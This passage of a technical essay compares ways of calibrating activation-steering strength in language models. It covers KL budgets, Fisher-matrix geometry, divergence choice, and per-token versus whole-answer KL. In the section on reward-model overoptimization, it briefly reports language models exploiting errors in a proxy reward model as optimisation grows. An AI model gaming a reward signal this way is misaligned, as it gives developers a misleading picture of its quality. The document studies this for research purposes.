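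Four models, seven behaviours, two steering directions and three budgets give 168 choices of steering strength. Some were zero, meaning no steering, and others were duplicates, which left 109 distinct operating points. Raj kept these fixed and tested them on new questions. The mean effect was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones, so the effects were real and stable.

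Capability was harder to preserve. An operating point passed if its effect was reliably above zero on new questions and its accuracy stayed within the same cautious limit on new benchmark items. At the 1-point budget, the rule chose no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed. At 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and at 5 points, 43 of 56. Reporting only the 1-point budget would make CAA look nearly useless, while reporting only the 3-point budget would hide how quickly its reliability drops when the budget is smaller.

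Raj also ran three controls at all 109 points: random directions of the same length, directions from the same examples with randomly swapped labels, and random directions with the same off-target KL. Their average effects in the four models were between −0.011 and 0.014, compared with 0.081 to 0.168 for CAA.

The frontier reflects losses only on the protected benchmarks. At the operating points for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among those benchmarks, fell by about 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, but an average loss of that size is hard to dismiss. The behavioural axis has a similar limit. When the models wrote free answers, steering could lower sycophancy from 2.29 to 1.35 on a four-point scale or raise it to 2.77, as intended, but hallucination rose from 1.86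 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered.

### KL as a common currency in reward optimisation

Plotting an effect against KL avoids choosing one strength, but equal KL may not mean an equal amount of intervention. Research on reward models gave an early reason to suspect this. A reward model predicts how much people will like a response, and developers use it to improve a language model in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

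The KL of best-of-n sampling follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the clean model's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses must all score lower. If there are no ties, the intervened-first KL over whole responses is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

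The formula gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4 samples and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. It doesn't depend on the reward model, so choosing the best of 1,000 by a meaningless score gives the same 5.9 nats as choosing by a perfect one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two methods on models of the GPT-3 series. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against these, and recorded the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores followed

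$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\alpha$ has nothing to do with a steering coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall, as the language model begins to exploit errors in the smaller reward model. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve and to get worse. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the original model, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning each step starts from the result of the previous one, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

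"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concluded that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". Changes unrelated to the reward can add KL without improving the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike in a plot of the gold score against the score from the smaller reward model. Even there, best-of-n sampling had the higher gold score at the low end of that axis, but reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

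These experiments are four years old and cover one reinforcement learning algorithm with mostly default settings. Later work has extended them without overturning the conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the win rate achievable at a given KL, so the improvement per nat depends on the objective even within this family of methods.

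Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit. In their simplified model, rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a KL of $K$ can raise the expected reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

whatever the method. For the best of 4 responses the limit is $1.13\sigma$, and choosing by the true reward achieves $1.03\sigma$, so best-of-n sampling can use its KL very efficiently. Aouad and colleagues also found that the best achievable gold score grew in the same way with the amount of preference data for best-of-n sampling and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The idealised form only reweights responses from the original model, however, and they did not train a model by reinforcement learning. Their agreement therefore doesn't contradict the difference that Gao and colleagues found.

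KL thus limits how much an intervention can achieve, and a method may fall far short of that limit. Equal KL therefore doesn't mean equal progress toward a goal, but KL is still useful for measuring how much a method changes the model's responses. If two methods reach the same gold score and one needs four times the KL, that method has changed the responses more for the same benefit, and a plot of gold score against KL shows this. In a comparison at one fixed KL, one method may still be improving while the other is already past its peak.

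### The cost of curves and the choice of region

Measuring a whole curve takes a lot of compute. The grid in *AxBench* requires 70,000 answers for each method at each layer, and a language model has to score them. A matched comparison also needs several runs to find the right coefficient, but most of these only require next-token probabilities. A curve takes more work mainly because text has to be generated and judged at every strength. Researchers can reduce this work by starting with a coarse grid and then adding strengths where the curves come close to each other.

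Another fair objection is that a curve gives researchers more room to favour their own method. They can emphasise the region where it beats the others, or choose a range of strengths that ends before it collapses. Splitting the data partly addresses this. Wu and colleagues scored each factor on instructions they had not used to choose it, and Raj did not revise an operating point after it failed on new data. Both procedures prevent researchers from mistaking a lucky result for a good setting. Researchers could still choose convenient benchmarks or budgets at the outset, so they should also fix those before seeing any results.

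Reducing the curve to the area under it makes the comparison depend on the range of strengths. Using areas, Pinto calculated an agent-to-chat ratio of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the model an attenuator. The same data gave a ratio of 1.11 at the highest strength, which makes it an amplifier. Neither confidence interval included 1. If two curves cross, it is better to report the crossing point with its uncertainty and the ranking on each side. In the invented case, one would report that A is better below 0.35 nats and B is better above it.

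## Why pushes of equal length change the output by different amounts

In Aparin and Gaintseva's tilting experiment, edits of equal length raised perplexity by quite different amounts. This gives us reason to doubt the assumption behind comparing interventions at equal length, which is that a push of a given length changes the output by about the same amount in any direction. For small pushes, we can calculate how much the direction matters and use the result to work out what would have to be true of a model for length to substitute for KL.

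### The KL of a small push

Let $p_i$ be the clean probability of token $i$, and suppose a push raises that token's logit by $\Delta_i$. The softmax formula gives the new probability:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta_j}}$$

Inserting this into the clean-first KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \ln\Big(\sum_i p_i\,e^{\Delta_i}\Big) - \sum_i p_i\Delta_i$$

So far this is exact. If the changes are small, we can replace $e^{\Delta}$ with $1+\Delta+\Delta^2/2$ and $\ln(1+x)$ with $x - x^2/2$. The logarithm then becomes $\sum_i p_i\Delta_i$ plus terms in $\Delta^2$. The second sum cancels the linear part, which leaves

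$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i\Delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\Delta_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

KL can have no linear term in the push, because it is zero without a push and never negative. A linear term would make it negative for a tiny push in one direction or its opposite.

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. A push that raises every logit equally has zero variance and leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Raising the logit of a single token with probability $q$ by 1 gives a variance of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a token at 50% and about 0.001 for a token at 0.1%. The same logit change therefore causes about 250 times as much KL for the token at 50%.

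### Carrying the matrix back through the layers

Researchers usually push on the activation $h$ at some intermediate layer, and the later layers turn this push into logit changes. The Jacobian $J$ describes how they do so for small pushes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which logit $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ of $h$ changes. A push of length $c$ along a unit vector $v$ therefore changes the logits by about $cJv$. Putting this into the variance gives

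$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^{\top}Fv, \qquad F = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J$$

The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the logits. In it, $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of clean probabilities. Multiplying the Fisher information by the Jacobian on both sides gives the pulled-back Fisher matrix $F$, which is defined at the layer of the push. $F$ differs between prompts, positions and layers. If every prompt in a set receives the same push, we can average $F$ over the prompts to get the KL strength for the set.

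Suppose two unit vectors have $v^{\top}Fv$ of 0.5 and 0.02:

| | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| $v^{\top}Fv$ | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| KL at $c = 1$ | 0.25 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Length needed for 0.1 nats | 0.63 | 3.16 |

The last row comes from solving the formula for the length, $c = \sqrt{2\kappa/v^{\top}Fv}$, where $\kappa$ is the target KL. The first vector shifts the output 25 times as much as the second at equal length, so the second push has to be five times as long to produce the same shift.

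Pushes of equal length cause equal KL in every direction only if $F$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed $F$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They split the space into perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest $v^{\top}Fv$, and found that this value fell by more than a factor of a million within the first few hundred directions. A push along one of the weaker directions would have to be over a thousand times as long as one along the strongest to cause the same KL, if the formula still held at that length.

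The sensitivity was also concentrated in few directions. By an entropy-based count, about 18 directions accounted for most of it at layer 3 and about 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B the count was only 3 to 6 out of 4,096, although Wang and colleagues could examine only the 50 strongest directions in those models. Dividing a push by the activation's norm, as the relative scales do, removes none of these differences, because the norm is the same for every direction at a given activation.

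### Effect per unit of KL

To compare directions by what they achieve at a given KL, let $s$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds of cheerful words, and let $\nabla s$ be its gradient, which contains the rate at which $s$ changes with each coordinate of $h$. A small push changes the score by about $c\,v^{\top}\nabla s$. If we set $c$ so that the KL is $\kappa$, the change is

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^{\top}\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Fv}}$$

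Suppose the first vector in the example raises the score by 1 per unit of length and the second by 0.3. At equal length, the first raises the score more than three times as much. But when both are scaled to change the output by 0.1 nats, the first raises the score by 0.63 and the second by 0.95.

The formula that Sadeghi and Becker used to predict the effects of their directions is a special case. They assumed that $\nabla s$ is parallel to the mean difference, and they measured the length at which each direction reached the budget instead of computing it from $F$.

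To find the best direction, we can substitute $u = F^{1/2}v$. The fraction becomes the projection of $F^{-1/2}\nabla s$ onto the direction of $u$, which is largest when the two are parallel. This gives

$$v^* \propto F^{-1}\nabla s, \qquad \Delta s_{\max} \approx \sqrt{2\kappa\;\nabla s^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla s}$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular and $F$ has no cross terms between them, the best direction combines them in the proportion $1/0.5$ to $0.3/0.02$, or 2 to 15. At a KL of 0.1 nats, this direction raises the score by 1.14. Steering along the gradient has the most effect per unit of length, but at the same KL it raises the score by only 0.69. It would need about 2.7 times the KL to match the best direction.

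Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found the same rule for spreading an intervention over time. They steered diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. If step $t$ contributes $s_t\alpha_t$ to the behaviour and adds $\frac{1}{2}c_t\alpha_t^2$ to the intervened-first KL, the best strength $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $s_t/c_t$. For two steps with the values from the example, equal strengths would raise the score by 0.81 at 0.1 nats, while the best allocation would raise it by 1.14.

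In practice, they couldn't observe $s_t$ or $c_t$, so they steered hardest when SAE features for the attribute were growing fastest. This balanced control and quality better than constant steering did, but it doesn't directly test the rule, because a feature's growth doesn't measure how much KL a push at that step would cause.

### What FishBack does with the matrix

Wang and colleagues turned $F^{-1}\nabla s$ into a steering method and compared it with existing ones by changing the form of the next verb, for example from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". In each context, they raised the new form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each share, they compared the methods' clean-first KL over all other tokens, with those tokens' probabilities rescaled to add up to one. They call this off-target KL, although they measured it on the steered prompts and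 not on neutral text.

FishBack takes up to 30 steps and recomputes the direction as the activation moves. Because $F$ is close to singular, steps along $F^{-1}\nabla s$ alone can make very little progress toward the new verb form. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity to $F$ before inverting it, and fix how much of each step goes along the gradient.

The table gives the median ratio of the other method's KL to FishBack's. It leaves out the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models.

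| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| The same procedure with the identity in place of $F$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The best of five baselines in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The third row is the best evidence that $F$ helps, because the other baselines also differ from FishBack in using one fixed direction for all contexts. FishBack had a lower KL than CAA in about 70% of their comparisons, and CAA did less damage in the rest.

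The ratios cover only cases in which both methods reached the target. Activation Addition reached 13% of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its median there comes from a small and probably favourable selection of cases. In Qwen, the version with the identity reached at most 36% of targets at any layer, while FishBack reached at least 68%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their direction minimises a quantity that includes both the KL over the other tokens and shifts in probability between different verbs, provided that all verb pairs keep the same odds between old and new form. They argue that the other tokens dominate this quantity because the verb forms carry little probability, but they had selected contexts in which the verb forms carried at least 70% of the probability. Their theory therefore doesn't guarantee the lower KL over the other tokens that they found in their experiments.

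In the larger models, the gain mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the layers. In Llama, 15 of 17 comparisons were statistically significant at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16, and 1 of 18 at layer 24. Wang and colleagues attribute this to $F$ becoming less uneven with depth, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio between the largest and smallest sensitivities they measured was almost the same at layers 16 and 24 (4,000 and 3,900). They also suggest that the gain depends on how the gradient is spread over the strong and weak directions. This second explanation fits the deepest layers better, because a measure of the gradient's alignment predicted which cases still benefited there.

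The last layer's Fisher matrix correctly describes the output, but it can be a poor guide to pushes made several layers earlier unless the Jacobian is used to carry it back. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used the matrix at earlier layers without this step. On GPT-2 Small, this caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much KL over the other tokens as the pulled-back matrix did, and at three of four layers it was worse than ignoring the geometry.

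### A distance defined by outputs

One could also use $F$ to redefine distance in activation space. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) argue in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that two activations producing the same output distribution should count as identical, however far apart they are in ordinary distance. Ordinary distance gives all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream equal weight, although most directions barely affect the output.

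They measure the difference between two output distributions by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For small changes, the squared distance is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so carrying it back through the Jacobian gives the same matrix $F$ up to a constant factor. They apply the distance to a simplified output, for example the seven weekdays plus one category for everything else.

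This argument is convincing if only the output in question matters. But a push can leave the next token unchanged and still affect later ones, because later positions read from the altered activations. A distance based on seven weekday tokens would also not reflect whether a push makes the rest of the answer rude.

Oozeer and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions such as which day comes three days after Monday. They then moved an activation at layer 28 gradually from one weekday to another, along the path that changes the output least in total. Computing the path with the real Jacobian took about three minutes of GPU time per pair of days. A small network trained to reproduce the output distances found almost the same path in about 30 seconds.

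The outputs along both paths stayed much closer to the model's normal outputs than those along a straight line, with deviations of 0.0085 and 0.101. The learned distance also did better for months (0.046 against 0.112), but worse for letters (0.035 against 0.026) and much worse for ages (0.53 against 0.19). Oozeer and colleagues checked it against the real Jacobian only for weekdays.

The comparison with the straight line is unequal, as they acknowledge, because their method replaced the entire activation and the straight-line method replaced only a 64-dimensional part of it. At the end of the path, where both methods should have arrived at the same day, the target day had a probability of 20% with their method and 5% with the straight line. The choice of path can't explain that difference. When they restricted their own method to the same 64 dimensions, it did no better than the straight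 line. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much an output-based distance improves steering. They did not test a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, which would have made the comparison equal.

### Large pushes

The quadratic formula can be wrong in either direction. In a two-token vocabulary, we can compare it with the true KL when a push raises the logit of "yes":

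| Clean probability of "yes" | Rise in its logit | Quadratic estimate | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.240 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.386 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.3 |

In the second row, "yes" is already close to certain, so raising its logit further adds KL only in proportion to the rise. In the last row, the clean model gave "yes" almost no probability, so the variance was tiny at the start and the formula underestimates the change once the token becomes likely. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, which uses the same quadratic as a penalty on steering, notes that neither the quadratic nor the KL bounds the other.

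These errors come from the softmax alone. In a real model, the later layers add more, because the Jacobian describes their response only near the clean activation. Once a push is large enough to force a fixed output, the KL levels off, but the formula's estimate keeps growing.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, observed such a plateau in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes both images and text as input. They used pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as one of a wolf howling at the sun. They applied a coefficient $\lambda$ to increase 20 heads' attention to the text and reduce 20 other heads' attention to the image, with negative $\lambda$ doing the reverse.

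The KL between outputs with and without the intervention rose steeply until $\lambda$ was about 3 in either direction. According to the plot's caption, it stabilised near $\lambda = 10$, but according to the text, it kept growing more slowly and settled only beyond 20, at about 12 for negative $\lambda$ and 18 for positive $\lambda$. Under the quadratic rule, the KL should have risen elevenfold between $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda = 10$. The model still wrote coherent captions at 3, but often repeated a fragment of a word at 10. This intervention scales attention weights, so the numbers don't apply to steering vectors.

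KL is a poor measure of strength on a plateau. Coefficients of 20 and 40 might both give 12 nats, so matching two methods at 12 nats hardly constrains the strength of either. The formula also can't produce the dips that Paulo and colleagues found in their binary searches, because $c^2$ only rises.

The direction seems to stay accurate for larger pushes than the KL estimate does. In a small artificial model where Wang and colleagues could compute everything exactly, they took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as the radius within which they could guarantee the estimate, yet the direction $F^{-1}\nabla s$ had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the true best direction. This is reassuring for choosing a direction, but the guarantee is very conservative and the artificial model is much simpler than a transformer.

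### Extrapolation and the cost of measuring F

If a coefficient $c_0$ causes a small KL $K_0$, the coefficient needed for a target KL of $\kappa$ can be estimated as $c_0\sqrt{\kappa/K_0}$, a formula *SteerCheck* also uses. For example, if a coefficient of 2 causes a KL of 0.001 nats, the estimate is about 6.3 for a target of 0.01 nats and 63 for 1 nat. The first estimate is probably good, but the second assumes that the KL stays quadratic over a thirtyfold increase in the push's length, and the true KL could be far higher or lower. The formula is therefore useful for choosing where to start a search, after which the KL should be measured at the estimated coefficient.

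Guaranteeing that the KL divergence stays below a limit would require an upper bound, not an approximation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits to analyse how large the KL divergence can become when a researcher adds a multiple of a unit vector. It then scales its steering vector based on this analysis.

Comparing given directions doesn't require the whole matrix. For one direction, we can run the model with and without a small push and compute

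$$v^{\top}Fv \approx \frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{c^2}$$

Computing $F$ this way takes two runs per prompt, the same number as measuring the KL directly at the strength the researcher plans to use, so it offers little advantage for a matched comparison of two existing vectors.

The matrix becomes useful when someone wants to find a better direction, but using it then takes a lot of computation. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues estimate its 50 strongest directions instead of computing the full matrix. This takes 140 products of $F$ with a vector for each context and layer, and each product requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. They also reuse the Jacobian from the starting point for all 30 steps. Recomputing it at each step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the errors in each new estimate outweighed the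 benefit of updating it.

At the strengths people use for steering, a measured curve of KL against push length is more informative than $F$ at the starting point. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) records such curves for pushes along different unit vectors at layer 6, averaging the clean-first KL over about two million tokens. The pushes go up to a length of 101, while two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so the curves extend well beyond small pushes. Two directions with the same $v^{\top}Fv$ could still produce different KL values as the pushes get longer.

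## Which divergence, on which text, over how many tokens

Measuring KL directly avoids the errors of the quadratic formula, but two groups that both match their methods at 0.5 nats may still have measured different quantities. One group may compute KL(clean ‖ intervened) and the other KL(intervened ‖ clean). They may also measure it on different text, such as only the next token after a Wikipedia sentence or every token of a long answer. Some of these choices hardly matter for weak interventions but can reverse a ranking when the interventions are strong.

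### Four ways to compare two distributions

Besides KL in its two orders, researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the total variation distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

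$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Both are the same in either order, and both have an upper limit, which is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for Jensen–Shannon and 1 for total variation. Total variation is also easy to interpret. A value of 0.1 means that no set of tokens, such as all cheerful words, has become more than 10 percentage points more or less probable. KL has no such limit, but in either order it bounds the total variation:

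$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a budget of 0.002 nats, like those of Sadeghi and Becker, guarantees that the probability of any set of tokens shifts by at most 3.2 percentage points on average. At 2 nats or more, the inequality is useless because total variation can't exceed 1.

The measures differ most when an intervention forces an output. For example, a four-token vocabulary might have clean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. One intervention raises the last token's probability to 0.97 and another raises it to 0.997, and in both cases the other three tokens split the remaining probability equally.

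| | Last token at 0.97 | Last token at 0.997 | Limit as it approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-first KL | 3.23 | 5.42 | none |
| Intervened-first KL | 2.78 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Total variation | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two interventions behave almost alike, since the model writes the last token nearly every time under both. The clean-first KL still rises by 2.2 nats because the other three tokens become ten times less probable, which adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats weighted by their combined clean probability of 0.95. Once an intervention forces the output, clean-first KL mostly measures how improbable the tokens the model almost never writes have become. A researcher who matches two such interventions at 5 nats is mostly adjusting these small probabilities, which hardly anyone reading the text would notice.

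As the forced token's probability approaches 1, intervened-first KL levels off at $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, where 0.05 is the token's clean probability, so it reflects how unlikely the token was under the clean model. If that clean probability were one in a million, with the other three tokens' probabilities scaled up to fill the gap, forcing the token to 0.97 would give an intervened-first KL of 13.3 nats instead of 2.8, while the clean-first KL would rise only from 3.2 to 3.6.

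The order can also reverse a ranking when neither intervention forces an output. Suppose that, from the same clean distribution, A nearly bans the second token, lowering its probability from 0.3 to 0.001, and B raises the last token's probability from 0.05 to 0.6. In each case, the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions.

| | A, nearly bans a token | B, promotes a rare token |
|---|---|---|
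| Clean-first KL | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| Intervened-first KL | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A is twice as strong as B by clean-first KL and less than a third as strong by intervened-first KL. The right order depends on what the researcher is worried about. Clean-first KL suits someone who wants to know whether the model still writes what it used to, because it grows when common tokens become rare. *DRIFT* (2026), which is about training a student model to imitate a teacher, similarly notes that KL with the teacher first strongly penalises missing probability mass. Intervened-first KL suits someone who worries that the steered model will write things the original almost never would.

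Jensen–Shannon is a good choice when some interventions may force an output, because a few extreme prompts can't dominate its average. However, very different coefficients give nearly the same value close to its upper limit. I would use total variation mainly to tell readers how much probability has moved.

For weak interventions, the choice between the first three measures matters much less. Both orders of KL reduce to the same quadratic formula, and Jensen–Shannon is about a quarter of it, so Sadeghi and Becker would probably have found the same ranking with any of them. Total variation can still rank interventions differently. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.51 and raising one from 0.001 to 0.011 both give a total variation of 0.01, but the clean-first KL is 38 times larger for the second change.

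### Random controls with equal divergence

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, changed the internal activations of eight open models and asked each model whether its computation had been altered. A model might answer yes just because its processing was disturbed in some general way, so he also pushed the activations in random directions as a control. He used Jensen–Shannon divergence to set the strength of the random pushes.

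Earlier studies of this kind gave the random push the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this makes the control too weak, because a random direction mostly misses the directions that the model uses and so disturbs the output less. He therefore runs the model with and without the intervention over the same fixed text, takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position and averages it to get $\bar D$. The length $\eta$ of the random push is then the one that comes closest to the real intervention's divergence:

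$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar D(\eta)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar D_{\text{int}}\big]\Big|$$

The search succeeded in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the random push had a divergence of 0.231 and the intervention 0.234. In Mistral-7B the random push was too strong, with a divergence of 0.080 against the intervention's 0.057. If divergence grows with the square of the push's length, as it does for small pushes, this push was about 18% too long. In the other six models, the random pushes had length one and were not calibrated.

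Ferrara's main result doesn't depend on the matching. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on the two calibrated models, the models' answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is practically chance. The comparison with random pushes is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a well-matched control, answered "no change" to every real intervention and to 96% of the random ones, so its answers varied too little for the control to explain much. Phi-4 reported a change after 58% of random pushes and 30% of real interventions. Ferrara takes such gaps as a sign that the answers respond to disturbance in general. That is plausible, but Phi-4 was one of the six models without calibration, and its random pushes may have disturbed the output more than the real interventions did.

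Two interventions matched on average divergence can also differ in how that divergence is spread over token positions. Ferrara defines both the mean and the maximum over positions, but the calibration uses only the mean.

### Movement toward a target

None of these divergences measures the direction in which the output moved. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) needed a measure that does for *What Drives Representation Steering?*, where they looked for the connections between parts of a model that carry the effect of refusal steering. For each connection, they estimate how the output would change if that connection carried its activations from a steered run while the rest of the model ran without steering. An important connection should move the output toward the steered output.

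Their directional KL is

$$m(P') = \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P') - \mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P')$$

where $P_0$ is the unsteered output, $P_s$ is the steered output and $P'$ is the output under test. (Cheng and colleagues label the steered run "clean", so their formula looks different at first.) The first term alone would be ordinary clean-first KL. An invented example with three possible openings of an answer shows why they subtract the second:

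| Output | Comply | Refuse | Other | KL from unsteered | Directional KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.27 |
| With connection A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With connection B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.07 |
| Steered | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Past the target | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 3.23 | 3.09 |

Connection B matters more than connection A by ordinary KL, although B produces neither compliance nor refusal. By directional KL, A covers about half the distance to the steered output and B less than a tenth.

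The last row shows that directional KL doesn't peak at the target, so an output that overshoots the target scores higher than the target does. This matters little when researchers insert parts of one steered run, because the movement ends roughly at the steered output. It would matter a great deal in a comparison of steering methods. For example, if the target were the output under the instruction "be cheerful" and each vector were scored by how far it moved the model toward that target, a vector that forces the same cheerful word every time might score highest. The second term alone, $\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P')$, would be safer for such comparisons because it is zero only at the target.

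Cheng and colleagues mainly measured the difference in logits between the tokens that the steered and unsteered models would pick, which is simpler than directional KL. The connections they found with directional KL reproduced the steering about as well as those they found with the logit difference.

### From one token to a whole answer

A steered model usually writes more than one token, and each token changes the text that the next one depends on. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over answers from the steered model gives the chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* states for answers of $T$ tokens:

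$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_u}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

As before, $\pi_u$ is the steered model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the clean one, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. As the subscript on the expectation indicates, the researcher has to measure each token's KL on text that the steered model wrote to get the intervened-first KL of whole answers.

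Measuring on text from the clean model can miss most of the change. Suppose the clean model begins its answers with "I" 99% of the time and "Ha" 1% of the time, and steering makes the two equally likely. After "I", the steered model continues exactly like the clean one. After "Ha", the two models differ by 2 nats on each later token. The first token contributes 1.6 nats whichever text we use. Ten more tokens contribute 10 nats on the steered model's own text, where half the answers begin with "Ha", but only 0.2 nats on clean text. Measuring on clean text therefore gives 1.8 nats instead of the full 11.6.

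Measuring KL on the clean model's text can also exaggerate the change. Scalena and colleagues found that steering toward Italian changes very little once an answer is well under way in Italian. On the steered model's own text, the KL might be 3 nats at the first token and 0.02 nats at each of the next 49, or about 4 nats in total. On an English answer from the clean model, the same vector pushes toward Italian at every token, so the KL might be 1 nat at each of the 50 tokens, or 50 nats in total.

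When the clean model comes first in the KL, the right text to measure it on is text the clean model generated. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that per-token KL, in either order, adds up to the KL between whole answers only on text from the model that comes first. The proof is about a student and a teacher model, but the result holds for any two models. KL measured on the other model's text, such as intervened-first KL on clean text, generally equals neither of the two whole-answer divergences. Wikipedia sentences come from neither model, so KL on them measures how much the intervention changes next-token predictions on those sentences and can't replace the KL between whole answers.

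*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* reports one of the crossed combinations and acknowledges that it isn't the KL of whole answers. On 100 prompts, the summed intervened-first KL along clean answers was 47.5 nats for the paper's own method, 162.2 for the same kind of steering without a penalty, and 303.9 for a competing method. The paper's method also had the highest reward. The gaps are large enough for a convincing comparison of disturbance on clean text. But the method's penalty also comes from clean text, which may favour it, and these figures don't show how far the steered models drift on their own answers.

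The choice of text matters less when steering is gentle. The same paper proves that, for answers of a fixed length, the gradients of the whole-answer KL and of a quadratic estimate on clean text differ only by terms of second order in the push. The proof doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay close under strong steering, and its error bounds grow with answer length.

*ADWIN* (2026) observed a similar drift between a student model and its teacher. As the student wrote more of its answer, the share of answers whose tokens had all been among the teacher's top choices collapsed quickly, and the teacher's predictions became less certain. A steered model could drift from the clean model's usual text in the same way, although the experiment didn't involve steering.

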